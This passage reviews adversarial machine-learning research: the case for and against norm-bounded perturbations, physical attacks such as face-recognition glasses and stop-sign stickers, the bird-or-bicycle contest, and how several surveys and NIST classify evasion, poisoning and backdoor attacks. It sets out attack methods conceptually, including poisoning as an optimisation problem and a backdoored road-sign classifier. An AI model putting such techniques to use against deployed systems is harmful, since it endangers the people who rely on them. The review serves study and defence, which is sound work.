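Norms can also fail in the other direction, because a change that is small in norm may look large. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of removing an important edge. In 2016, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* acknowledged that norms need not match perception, but called the choice of norm a technical point "of little importance in practice".

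Many researchers seem to have copied the choice of pixel norms from one another. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with more than 100 citations, used pixel norms in their attacks. About half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception. The rest gave no justification.

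That paper also reports experiments on how people perceive small changes. An earlier study by Sharif and colleagues had compared human judgements only with the L0, L2 and L∞ norms. The 2019 experiments also tested other measures, including structural similarity, which compares local patterns, and distances computed inside a neural network. The results gave reason for caution about using any of these measures to define a "small change". The paper offers no replacement, so an evaluator who gives up norms still has to ask people.

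### Glasses, road signs and moving cameras

Some researchers tested whether adversarial examples still work outside a computer. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes two well-known cases. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues used full knowledge of a face-recognition network to design a pair of glasses that would fool it. When a 40-year-old man wore them, the network identified him as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time. In 2017, Eykholt and colleagues put stickers, some of which looked like ordinary graffiti, on a stop sign, and a network classified it as a different sign.

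Both attacks are physically possible, but neither justifies a small norm bound. Gilmer and colleagues call the altered signs "far from subtle" and say that the signs fit the usual rules only if the budget is a fairly large number of changed pixels. An impostor at a guarded entrance has to fool the guard as well as the camera, and a good mask could do both without the glasses.

*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) argues that success rates measured on single photographs may exaggerate the danger. A camera in a moving car sees a sign from many distances and angles. A pattern that fools the network in one frame may fail in the next, and the car can combine what it sees over time.

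In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) answered part of this objection a few months later. They attacked Faster R-CNN and YOLO, which locate and name the objects in a picture. Their altered images kept working across sequences of frames, and they also made physical objects that fooled the detectors. But the attack needed large perturbations. A moving camera therefore doesn't rule out an attack, but it does mean that the smallest perturbation that fools a network in one frame is a poor guide to how large a perturbation the attacker needs.

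*Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that object tracking in a vehicle, which combines information across frames, makes attacks harder, but that carefully made examples still get through. Even an attack that reliably fools the detector need not cause an accident, because the rest of the car may compensate. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) examines this possibility for the whole driving system. Someone classifying a physical attack should therefore record whether the researchers tested a single photograph, a sequence of frames or a complete vehicle.

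### Bird or bicycle

If an attacker may submit any picture, nobody can work out the correct label from a nearby original, so people have to judge each one. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest on this basis, with a task simple enough for the judges to agree. A model had to decide whether a picture showed a bird or a bicycle, or abstain.

An attacker would win by submitting a picture that every judge considered clearly a bird but that the model confidently labelled a bicycle, or the reverse. At least three people would judge each picture, and the object would have to be real, complete and unobstructed. One such mistake would defeat a defence.

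Unlike in the 2017 competition, attackers would receive the defence's code and trained model. To stop a model from abstaining on everything, the rules required correct answers on 80% of a secret set of ordinary pictures. Half of the prize money would go to the first defence that remained unbroken for 90 days after the organisers offered a prize for breaking it.

The attacker in the "unrestricted" contest could use any picture of a bird or a bicycle, but it had to be a clear one, so the input counts as content-constrained in Gilmer's list, not unconstrained. Nguyen and colleagues' noise-like fooling images would not have qualified, because no judge would call them birds. A defence that succeeded in the contest might still fail to protect a stolen phone, since a thief can show the phone anything.

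Before the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with fixed attacks: rotations and shifts, an L∞ attack that used scores, and the Boundary Attack under L2. They expected some teams to beat these without solving the real problem, and built such a defence themselves. It added random noise to each picture and returned only 0 or 1 instead of scores. This defeated both norm-based attacks by spoiling the information they used, but made the model no better at recognising birds.

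The contest's page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists these results among others. The percentages give accuracy when the model may abstain on a fifth of the pictures:

| Defence | Submitted | Rotations and shifts | L∞ attack | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network trained on birds and bicycles | October 2018 | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| TRADESv2 | January 2019 | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
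| Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato's defence | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last status report is from April 2020, according to a copy of the page on the software index Ecosyste.ms. The organisers were then checking Qin and Uesato's entry and "preparing to launch" the full contest. The project's code last changed in September 2020, according to Good First Issue, another index. The full contest therefore seems never to have started. The perfect scores cover only three fixed attacks, and the contest never tested that defence against attackers who could choose their own pictures, which was its purpose.

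*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a later contest that moved unrestricted attacks from two classes to ImageNet.

### The case for keeping norms

The bird-or-bicycle rules show why researchers had preferred norms. At least three people had to look at every picture, and each team could submit only ten a day. With a small norm bound, the altered picture keeps the original's label, so a computer can check thousands of attacks without human reviewers.

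Gilmer and colleagues wrote that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had originally intended norm-bounded examples as a "toy problem" that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems. Goodfellow still defended such work in 2018 as basic research that might later help security.

Results so far give little support to this hope. The best defences trained on perturbations within the norm, but Mądry's network and the rotation tests show that little of that protection carried over to changes outside it. Evaluation also proved harder than expected. Finding the worst altered picture within the budget is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known efficient method always works, although checking any one picture is easy. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences whose reported robustness later attacks disproved.

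Brown and colleagues add that norm bounds cover a vanishingly small share of all possible images. They took ImageNet's 40,152 test pictures at 229 by 229 pixels and an L∞ budget of 16 out of 255. Each pixel can then take about 32 of its 256 values, so the share is at most

40,152 × (32/256)^(229²)

The paper reports the result as about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁹⁴, but its formula gives roughly 1 in 10⁴⁷³⁵⁴. Either number overstates the problem, because almost all possible images are meaningless noise that no attacker would need. The rotation results are better evidence that norms leave out changes that matter.

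As a compromise, Gilmer and colleagues suggest tests that can still be scored automatically. Researchers would collect several families of changes that preserve content, such as rotations, new backgrounds and added lines, and keep some families out of training. Accuracy on those would show whether a defence works against changes its designers had not prepared for. The tests would cover the simple methods that known attackers use, but would not establish safety against an attacker who searches for the worst case.

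Norms have nevertheless remained the standard for images, as on the RobustBench leaderboard. The older motivation also survives in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025), which describes the perturbations as both imperceptible to human eyes and a huge risk to automated driving. Gilmer and colleagues had questioned that pairing seven years earlier.

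By contrast, researchers who study language models usually let the attacker enter any text, without limiting how much an input can change, since any text might lead a model to break its safety rules. This is closer to what a real user can do, but it makes defences harder to compare because there is no shared limit to test them under.

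## Comparing the classifications in the surveys

Several surveys published between 2016 and 2018 classify attacks on machine learning. Four of them label the same attack differently, and two have no label for some attacks, mostly because the surveys differ in scope.

The earliest of the four surveys, from 2016, is by Papernot, McDaniel, Sinha and Wellman. It is a systematisation-of-knowledge paper (SoK), a common format in computer security for organising and assessing existing work instead of presenting a new attack or defence. Papernot and colleagues saw a need for one because research on attacks was scattered across machine learning, security, statistics and the theory of computation, with no shared vocabulary.

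### Security goals and the data pipeline

Papernot's group started from three properties that security engineers traditionally try to protect: confidentiality, integrity and availability. An attack on confidentiality exposes the model or its data, and an attack on integrity makes the model produce outputs the attacker chooses. The group added privacy as a fourth property, closely related to confidentiality. A bank that hides its trading model from customers is protecting confidentiality, while patients who don't want other users to extract their records from a medical model want privacy.

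The survey classifies attacks by these goals and by the point at which the attacker interferes. In a self-driving car, a camera photographs a road sign, software turns the photograph into numbers, a network calculates a probability for each label, and the car brakes. An attacker may be able to write numbers directly into the network's input, or only to put something in front of the camera. The survey's table of attacks on trained models separates these cases as "full" access and access "through pipeline only". It puts an experiment by Kurakin and colleagues in the second group because they gave the network photographs of printed adversarial examples, which it still mislabelled.

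For attacks on training, the scheme ranks what the attacker can do from weakest to strongest:

1. Read some or all of the training data.
2. Inject new training examples.
3. Modify existing examples.
4. Tamper with the learning algorithm, which the survey calls logic corruption.

An attack on the training data is usually limited by the share of the data the attacker controls, rather than by a norm. The survey cites a result by Kearns and Li that a learner can reach an error rate of ε only if the attacker controls at most ε/(1 + ε) of the examples. For an error rate of 10%, the limit is about 9% of the examples.

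### The "no free lunch" claim

The 2016 version also contains new theory, which is unusual for an SoK. Papernot and colleagues assume that an attacker is present with probability q. L is the lowest average loss that any model of a given type, such as a linear classifier, can achieve on ordinary inputs. They call an attack α-effective if even the model of that type best suited to the attacker's inputs has a loss of L + α on them. Every model of that type then has an expected loss of at least

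(1 − q)·L + q·(L + α) = L + qα.

If L is 0.05, α is 0.20 and an attacker is present 10% of the time, the loss is at least 0.07. More training data can't lower this bound, because it is already based on the best possible model of that type for each kind of input.

A more complex type of model may do better. If it can lower the loss by at least β on any inputs, the second theorem guarantees a model with a loss below L + qα − β. With β at 0.03, that bound is 0.04. But the guarantee holds only against an attack designed for the simpler type. Complex models also need more data, and with too little they may fit quirks of the training examples instead of the general pattern. Resilience therefore requires more data, or a compromise on complexity if the data set can't grow.

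Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, summarise the theorem as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The SoK's abstract also describes the two as opposed, but Papernot and colleagues argue that the choice between robustness and better prediction is a false one, since nobody can fool a classifier that is right about every input. The lower bound is also weaker than its name suggests, because it assumes that an effective attack exists, and the researchers left open when one does.

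The version published at the EuroS&P security conference in 2018 drops the theorems and most of the learning theory and game theory behind them. It adds a trust model, which defines how far the data's owners, the system's providers, its users and outsiders can each be trusted. In this version, Papernot and colleagues point out that an attacker can corrupt the learning algorithm by colluding with an untrusted party that trains the model.

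The SoK's advice on adversarial training also changed. The 2016 version described training on examples from all known attacks as essential. According to the 2018 version, such training can never cover every possible input, and models need to become better at detecting when their predictions are uncertain. A citation of "the SoK" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the version.

### Goal, knowledge, capability and strategy

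Biggio and Roli describe an attacker by goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. The goal includes which inputs the attacker wants misclassified, which wrong labels count as success, and the type of security violation, taken from Barreno's scheme. Capability covers whether the attacker can change training data or only test data, and what the changes must preserve.

Strategy turns the other three into an optimisation problem. For evasion, the attacker looks for the input that the fixed model gets most badly wrong. Poisoning is harder to calculate because every change to the training data also changes the model:

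maximise over D_p: L(D_val, w*), where w* minimises the training loss on D_tr ∪ D_p

Here D_p is the set of poisoned examples, D_tr is the clean training data, and D_val is a separate clean set on which the attacker measures the damage. To cause particular errors, the attacker gives the examples in D_val the desired wrong labels and minimises the loss instead.

Biggio and Roli's summary table uses only the goal and the main capability:

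| Attacker can change | Integrity | Availability | Privacy or confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Evasion | – | Copying the model or reconstructing private data through queries |
| Training data | Poisoning for particular errors, including backdoors | Poisoning for as many errors as possible | – |

Attacks that fit the empty cells may still be possible. Papernot and colleagues give an example for the first, in which an attacker shows a self-driving car images that make it stop, so that its owner can't use it. They argue that the second is empty because the secrecy of data during training depends on who can access the computers that hold it, which is an ordinary security problem. That explains why the surveys had little to put there, but it doesn't rule out an attacker who poisons a model to make it leak more later.

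Another survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), argues that the early scheme by Barreno's group was comprehensive enough to include adversarial examples. The scheme does include them, as attacks on a trained model, but it has no category for the size of the change to the input. Biggio and Roli's constraints on data manipulation cover this.

### Surveys organised by algorithm and perturbation

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, by Akhtar and Mian, reads more like a reference book than a classification. It separates attacks tested in the laboratory from those tested in the real world, and attacks on image classifiers from attacks on other tasks. Its section on classifiers lists attacks by name, mostly in chronological order. The entry on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) gives the formula, its variants and typical results, such as error rates of 63% to 69%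 on ImageNet for perturbation budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

The survey begins with a glossary, which is useful because many terms sound alike. For example, "adversarial training" in the glossary means a defence, while Biggio and Roli use "adversarial training examples" for poisoned data.

Yuan and colleagues classify each attack along nine axes in three groups. The options below include some that appear only in their results table:

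| Group | Axis | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Falsification | False positive, false negative |
| | Knowledge | White-box, black-box |
| | Specificity | Targeted, non-targeted |
| | Attack frequency | One-time, iterative |
| Perturbation | Scope | Individual, universal |
| | Limitation | Optimised, constraint, none |
| | Measurement | Lp norms, PASS, element-wise, none |
| Benchmark | Data set | MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet, others |
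| | Victim model | GoogLeNet, VGG, AlexNet and others |

"Optimised" corresponds to a minimum-distance attack and "constraint" to a fixed-budget attack. PASS is a similarity score that first aligns the altered image with the original, so a slight shift or rotation barely lowers it.

For images, a false negative is a recognisable object that the network misclassifies, and a false positive is a meaningless image that it labels with confidence. Nguyen's fooling images therefore fit this scheme, although they are the only attack in the false-positive row.

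The name "attack frequency" is misleading because it refers to the number of steps in the calculation, not how often anyone attacks. Yuan and colleagues add that iterative attacks need more queries to the target, but this is true only of attacks that query it at each step.

The benchmark axes describe the experiment rather than the attacker. They help readers find comparable results, but testing an attack on another data set doesn't change what kind of attack it is.

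### Three attacks under four schemes

Two examples show how far the schemes agree. In the first, an attacker with full knowledge of a network uses FGSM to alter a photograph and accepts any wrong label. In the second, Papernot's group attacks MetaMind through a substitute model.

The third is a backdoor, a hidden flaw that an attacker builds into a model and triggers later. For example, an attacker could publish a road-sign classifier that works normally on ordinary signs but classifies a stop sign with a particular mark as a speed-limit sign. A developer who uses the model or trains it further for another product may inherit the flaw.

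| Scheme | FGSM photograph | Attack on MetaMind | Backdoored classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | Inference, integrity, white-box | Inference, integrity, black-box | Training, integrity; modified data or logic corruption |
| Biggio and Roli | Evasion, integrity, perfect knowledge | Evasion, integrity, zero knowledge | Poisoning, integrity, one chosen label |
| Akhtar and Mian | White-box, non-targeted, one-step, L∞ | Black-box, non-targeted | No term in the glossary |
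| Yuan and colleagues | White-box, non-targeted, one-time, no limitation | Black-box, non-targeted; number of steps unclear | Excluded |
| Result | Agreement except on the limit | Agreement on black-box, conflict over queries | Agreement between two schemes, no place in the others |

The surveys disagree about FGSM because Yuan's table contains a mistake. The method has an L∞ limit, as Akhtar and Mian state. The table also lists universal perturbations as "optimised", although the formula Yuan and colleagues print for them sets a fixed limit. Entries taken from this table are worth checking against the original papers.

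Yuan's axes don't make clear which part of the MetaMind attack to classify. The final FGSM calculation takes one step, but training the substitute took thousands of queries. The SoK's table lists the attack under "input x only", where "only" means that the attacker did not see the probabilities. The phrase wrongly suggests that the attacker saw no outputs, when the attack depended on MetaMind's labels.

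The SoK cites no work on backdoors, so its entry in the last column applies its scheme to an attack the paper doesn't discuss. It does describe a similar attack, in which a spammer puts the same keyword in many spam messages that a filter will learn from, then sends spam without the keyword. Like a backdoor, this takes one action during training and another afterwards.

Biggio and Roli classify backdoors as changes to training data. But they say that the attacker may also alter the trained model itself, which their division into training data and test data does not cover. Yuan and colleagues excluded attacks on training for lack of space, so the gap in their scheme is not evidence of how important backdoors are.

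The schemes conflict more sharply over an attacker who knows a network's architecture but not its parameters. Papernot and colleagues classify this attacker as white-box, Biggio and Roli as grey-box, and Akhtar and Mian as black-box. Yuan's definitions don't cover this attacker, because "white-box" requires complete knowledge and "black-box" allows access only to the model's outputs.

The surveys are just as inconsistent in their use of "integrity." *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* describes an attack that raises a classifier's overall error rate. Papernot and colleagues discuss it under attacks on integrity, whereas Biggio and Roli count it as an attack on availability. Biggio and Roli's label is more informative because it distinguishes making a classifier useless from getting one particular input past it.

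### Which scheme to use

The SoK suits a review of a complete product because it covers everything from the sensor to the action and, in the 2018 version, includes the question of who can be trusted. Biggio and Roli's scheme is better for planning a security test of one classifier, because it turns a description of the attacker into a calculation that the tester can run and distinguishes the two meanings of "targeted".

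Akhtar and Mian's survey is the most convenient for looking up a named image attack. Yuan's axes work well for comparing many published experiments if the reader adds the number of queries and the size of the perturbation budget. The kinds of input that Gilmer and colleagues describe are more useful than any of the four for judging whether a real attacker would respect that budget.

*The Attack Generator* (2019) is an attempt to merge earlier taxonomies by separating who created a perturbation from which strategy produced it. The division is sensible because an expert with full access to the model and an outsider with a substitute model can both run FGSM.

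### What became standard

In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2 E2025. Its section on predictive models, which assign labels or numbers instead of generating text or images, sorts attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are to disrupt availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy, the same three as in Biggio and Roli's table. The attacker's knowledge can be white-box, grey-box or black-box.

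NIST lists control of the model separately from control of the training data, so an attacker who alters a finished network now fits a clear category. It classifies backdoors as integrity violations and poisoning that degrades a model in general as an availability attack, as Biggio and Roli did. Biggio and Roli left the cell for availability attacks at test time empty, and NIST now fills it with queries that make a model use excessive time or energy.

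Black-box evasion is also still divided into attacks that use scores and attacks that use only labels. The word "targeted" remains ambiguous, because "targeted poisoning" in NIST's taxonomy means poisoning aimed at particular inputs, which is the older sense of the word.

Yuan's attack frequency and benchmark did not become main axes, and neither did the norm or the perturbation budget. Two evasion attacks can therefore have the same NIST classification even if one is allowed to change each pixel ten times as much as the other.

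## Checking which research community a classification was written for

"Targeted" has two meanings because two groups of researchers classified attacks for different purposes. Security researchers wanted to protect systems, while machine-learning and computer-vision researchers wanted to understand why networks fail. Knowing a classification's purpose makes it easier to interpret, but the conference that published it is only a weak clue to that purpose.

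### Where the work appeared

Biggio and Roli list several meetings to show that the subject was well established before 2014. A 2007 workshop at NIPS covered machine learning in adversarial environments for computer security, and a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* followed. In 2013 researchers met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science seminars. AISec, a workshop on artificial intelligence and security, reached its tenth edition in 2017.

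The two communities were never fully separate. NIPS and ICML are both machine-learning conferences, and Biggio's group published its poisoning attack on support vector machines at ICML in 2012. After Szegedy's paper appeared at ICLR in 2014, though, much of the work on attacks and defences went to ICLR, NIPS, ICML and CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference.

A later count by venue supports this. Zhang sorted 1,162 papers on attacks and defences cited in 16 SoK reviews and found that AI conferences and journals had published 629 of them, and security ones 279. Zhang had looked for the reviews at security and privacy venues, so the reviews' bibliographies probably don't favour AI venues. But the papers date from 2010 to 2025 and include attacks on privacy and on language models, so the count doesn't separate adversarial examples from other attacks, or the years before 2014 from those after.

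*Landseer* (2026), a study of machine-learning defences, selected 54 works. Of these, 28 appeared at NeurIPS (the later name of NIPS), ICML or ICLR, and seven appeared at the four major security conferences. Research on attacks against tabular data, such as records of bank transfers, is more scattered. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 papers from 46 venues.

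### How many papers there are

Biggio and Roli report that more than 150 papers appeared on the preprint site arXiv in the two years before their survey. They give this number in a sentence about countermeasures, so it is unclear whether it also includes papers on attacks.

Carlini (2018) published a reading list that links to his unfiltered list of adversarial-example papers. The unfiltered list had more than 1,000 entries by November 2019. It grew by roughly 2,000 papers a year from then until he stopped updating it in September 2025, when it had 13,697, according to Waseda University's *New pages*.

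A group at Waseda now continues the list with a classifier trained on Carlini's entries. The new list includes any paper that the classifier rates at least 40% likely to belong. The August 2026 entries include a paper on detecting SQL injection, an attack on website databases, so the new list is broader than its title suggests.

Two other counts use different rules. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) describes a search of 612,495 arXiv papers from ten years, which used a program to pick out possible papers on adversarial examples and then a language model to pick out possible defences. The Emerging Technology Observatory's research almanac counts English-language articles on adversarial machine learning in general. It lists 8,984 articles with at least one author in China, or 27% of the world total, which implies about 33,000 worldwide.

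| Source | Period | What it includes | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and Roli | Two years before their survey | arXiv papers, possibly only on defences | Over 150 |
| Carlini | Up to November 2019 | Adversarial-example papers | Over 1,000 |
| Carlini | Up to September 2025 | The same list | 13,697 |
| Waseda University | September 2025 to September 2026 | arXiv papers chosen by a classifier | 2,806 |
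| *AutoAdvExBench* | Ten years | arXiv papers possibly on adversarial examples | Just over 10,000 |
| *AutoAdvExBench* | Ten years | The subset possibly on defences | 1,652 |
| Emerging Technology Observatory | 2019–2024 | English-language articles on adversarial machine learning | About 33,000 |

Combining these rows into one growth curve would make changes in definition look like changes in research. Only the two Carlini rows count the same list at different times, and neither is broken down by venue.

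### When the field began

Biggio and Roli object to papers that treat 2014 as the field's starting date. They trace the field to work by Dalvi and colleagues on spam filters in 2004, and mention earlier experiments in which fake fingerprints fooled biometric systems. The October 2018 survey *Adversarial Examples* also gives 2004 and criticizes later papers for often overlooking the early work. Serban and colleagues repeated the date in 2020 in nearly the same words, so the two surveys are not independent evidence.

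The reference lists of the first deep-network papers support the complaint. Szegedy and colleagues cite 13 works, none on attacks against classifiers. The closest precedent they name is hard-negative mining, in which developers find training examples that a model gets badly wrong and train it further on them. Goodfellow and colleagues cite 19 works, none on spam, malware or the security of machine learning. They credit Szegedy's group with discovering that several kinds of model are vulnerable. They also stress that linear classifiers have the problem, something spam researchers had known about linear filters for years.

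But neither paper claims to have founded a field. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" and presented their result as evidence against an assumption about how networks generalise. Biggio and Roli themselves call the two groups' 2013 work a parallel discovery.

Biggio and Roli charge later papers with rediscovering substitute models and projected gradients. The charge is fair for the basic ideas, since Biggio's group had used both in 2013. But the later work added to them. Papernot's attacker had the target model label newly generated inputs, and Mądry's group used projected gradients to train a network as well as to attack it. Training against attacks had a partial precedent, since Dalvi and colleagues had repeatedly retrained a classifier on simulated attacks. Biggio and Roli also have an interest in the dispute, because much of the overlooked work is their own.

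The move to machine-learning conferences doesn't fully explain why people forgot the earlier research. Biggio and Roli list eight papers in computer security, and only three in computer vision, that give the wrong starting date for the research.

Credit has since become more even. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which Goodfellow co-authored, cites both Szegedy's and Biggio's groups for adversarial examples, and Carlini's reading list starts with Biggio's 2013 paper. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* still dates the problem to 2013, which is reasonable because it is discussing deep learning.

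### A benchmark or an attacker

Machine-learning researchers often compare methods on a shared data set with a single score. A norm bound suits this practice because researchers can use it to rank defences without describing a criminal or a product. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* found that even at machine-learning venues, most papers on attacks and defences tested models that process images.

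Security researchers more often start with an attacker and a system. Biggio and Roli give the example of image spam. In 2005 spammers began to put their messages inside pictures, where text filters couldn't read them. Defenders responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then added noise to defeat it. A pixel budget would have been of little use here, because the spammer only needed the advertisement to be readable to people.

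These two approaches can rank the same classifiers in opposite orders. Before 2010 some researchers defended linear spam filters by spreading the weights more evenly over the words, so that a spammer had to change more of them. Suppose one filter has the weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and another has (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), both with an L2 norm of 1, and a message starts equally far from the threshold of each.

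| What the attacker may change | Largest shift, uneven weights | Largest shift, even weights |
|---|---|---|
| One input, by 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Every input, by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The filter with even weights is safer than the one with uneven weights against a spammer who changes one word, but less safe under an L∞ budget. Any claim that either filter is "more robust" therefore has to specify the kind of change.

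Norm bounds also appeared at security conferences. Carlini and Wagner presented their L0, L2 and L∞ attacks at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) in 2017. Other leading attacks had appeared at such conferences in 2016, including the hidden voice commands at USENIX Security and the face-recognition glasses at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS). Norms are easy to apply to images, and the popularity of image data probably did more to spread norm bounds than the choice of conference.

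A shared score also helps by making a lack of progress visible. *Position* (2025) argues that progress has been slow even on "toy" problems such as small perturbations, and that security problems for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

### What the 2026 incentives paper counts

Zhang argues that research on AI security rewards attacks more than defences. In Zhang's table, the 2018 SoK by Papernot's group cites 40 attack papers and 22 defence papers, or about 1.8 attack papers for each defence paper. These numbers describe only that paper's bibliography, so they don't measure how many attacks or defences existed in 2018 or how well any of them worked.

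Zhang classified each cited paper by its main contribution and left out surveys, benchmarks and papers with no clear main contribution. After removing duplicates, the 16 reviews cited 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24. The ratio varies widely between conferences:

| Type of conference | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| Security | USENIX Security 3.50; IEEE S&P 3.00; NDSS 2.33; CCS 1.95 |
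| Computer vision | ECCV 17.00; ICCV 10.00; CVPR 4.64 |
| General AI and machine learning | ICLR 0.95; ICML 0.84; NeurIPS 0.82; AAAI 0.71 |

*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* found a similar pattern in more than 400 papers published over three years at six leading conferences. About 74% of the papers at machine-learning venues dealt with defences, compared with 40% at vision venues. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and four on defences against them at IEEE S&P and USENIX Security in 2023.

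Zhang's overall ratio depends heavily on which reviews are included. Counting duplicates, the 16 bibliographies list 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, or 1.40 attacks per defence. Excluding the review of black-box attacks by Suya and colleagues lowers the ratio to 1.10, while excluding instead a review of defences with mathematical guarantees raises it to 1.92. Most of the reviews still cite more attacks than defences. Zhang puts the number at 11 of the 16, although the table shows 12.

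Zhang reports an average of 2.15 attacks per defence for a further 21 surveys. This figure is the average of the surveys' individual ratios, which were available for only 15 of them, so a few lopsided surveys can raise it sharply. Dividing the average number of attack papers (41.8) by the average number of defence papers (29.3) gives a ratio of about 1.4.

### Why attacks may be easier to publish

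Zhang's main explanation is that an attack needs to succeed only once, while a defence must withstand many attacks and keep the model useful. An attack paper can also count as new if it applies a known technique to another target or tests an untried threat model. This may encourage researchers to define new classes of attacker. It therefore helps to check whether a new class describes a different attacker or only a combination of conditions that no earlier paper had covered.

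Defence papers face more suspicion. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* describes a defence that ICLR rejected in 2020 after a reviewer called it a clever version of gradient masking. The paper objects that reviewers can reject a defence over possible adaptive attacks without having a specific one in mind. The reviewer's concern was reasonable, since so many defences had failed because of gradient masking, but a named attack would have been stronger evidence.

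The publication counts can't show that reviewers prefer attacks, because they don't include rejected papers. Security conferences may receive fewer defence papers. Companies may also keep their defences secret, as Zhang acknowledges.

Zhang considers the objection that a young field has to understand its threats before it can defend against them, and replies that the gap grew between 2017 and 2022, as the field matured. This is a good argument for well-studied areas such as adversarial examples, but weaker for new kinds of system. Another objection is that the problem is too little use of existing defences, rather than too few new ones. Zhang partly accepts this and proposes no specific change to the incentives.

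### Signs of a classification's purpose

The wording of a paper is a better guide to its purpose than the name of the conference:

| What to check | Written for a benchmark | Written for a security analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A data set and a budget | An attacker and a system |
| "Targeted" | One chosen wrong label | Chosen inputs or users |
| Limit on the change | A norm | Whatever the attack must preserve |
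| Main result | Accuracy under attack | Harm to the system or its users |

Many papers mix the two columns. Biggio and Roli warn in a footnote that one paper uses "targeted" for attacks aimed at a chosen label, and elsewhere they list the same paper under computer security. A reader who guessed the meaning of "targeted" from the paper's field would have misclassified its attacks.

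## Checking what a classification leaves out

A classification written for a benchmark can be correct in every entry and still leave out the harm an attack does. Suppose a small firm takes its orders by e-mail, receives 100 legitimate messages a day, and retrains its spam filter each week on the mail its staff have sorted. A competitor sends it a dictionary attack, which is spam full of ordinary words. In the tests by Barreno's group, such an attack cut the share of legitimate mail labelled "ham" from 97% to 47%. At those rates, the firm's filter would hold back another 50 legitimate messages a day.

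The usual entries for an attack on an image classifier look like this for the lost mail:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Norm and budget | Zero, because the attacker never touches the lost messages |
| Target label | "Spam", the only wrong label a genuine message can get |
| Queries | None |

An ordinary mistake by a filter that nobody has attacked would get the same entries. The entries would also be the same whether the firm lost one newsletter or a month of orders.

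The best evidence that the image work pushed such harms aside comes from Gilmer and colleagues. The standard measure in the defence papers they surveyed, and sometimes the only one, was the error rate under the worst perturbation the attack could find:

E[ 1( f(x + δ) ≠ y ) ]

The term 1(…) is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over inputs x with correct labels y. The formula starts from a finished model f and counts every error equally. It leaves out training data, costs, the passage of time and any person who checks the result. Gilmer and colleagues picked these papers because they defended against perturbations, so the survey shows what that literature left out but can't show that research on other attacks shrank.

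### Attacks on the training data

Earlier researchers studied what an attacker could do by supplying a model's training data. Biggio and Roli date the first of these poisoning attacks to between 2006 and 2010. Besides the attack on SpamBayes, researchers misled a program that writes signatures for recognising malware, and corrupted a detector of unusual network traffic by sending it meaningless traffic during training.

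The perturbation papers deliberately left out attacks on the training data, since they assume the attacker acts only after training. Adversarial training does change the training data, but the model's designer adds the altered examples.

Researchers continued to study attacks on training and on the confidentiality of models and data in other papers. *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a 2022 survey of practitioners by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, cites three 2017 papers on backdoors, a 2016 paper on model extraction (copying a model through queries) and a 2017 paper on membership inference (working out whether a given record was in the training data). In 2018 Siva Kumar and colleagues discussed the law on perturbations and also on poisoning, compromised suppliers, model stealing and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's outputs).

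Comparing the list of five papers with Gilmer's list of fifty-odd would prove little, because neither was meant to be complete. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) states that most research on attacks concerns evasion, but it relies on earlier work for this claim and gives no count. The older concerns probably received a smaller share of attention but did not disappear.

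### False alarms and what they cost

Barreno's group treated availability as a separate kind of harm. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) lists it as a goal of poisoning but not of evasion, so researchers who study only evasion have little reason to consider it.

In an evasion attack, the attacker writes the message that the filter gets wrong, but here the customers wrote the lost messages and the attacker never saw them. So no limit on how far the attacker may change a message would have protected the firm's orders.

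An attacker may aim only to cause false alarms. Biggio and Roli mention an accusation that the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab planted false-positive examples in VirusTotal, a shared file-scanning service, to damage competing products. Kaspersky denied it, so the case is better evidence of a plausible motive than of an actual attack.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how much errors cost. Suppose two filters each make 20 mistakes on the firm's 500 daily messages, so both are 96% accurate. The first loses one order and lets 19 spam messages through, while the second loses 19 orders and lets one spam message through. If a lost order costs $50 and a delivered spam message costs ten cents of someone's time, the first filter's mistakes cost the firm $51.90 a day and the second's cost $950.10.

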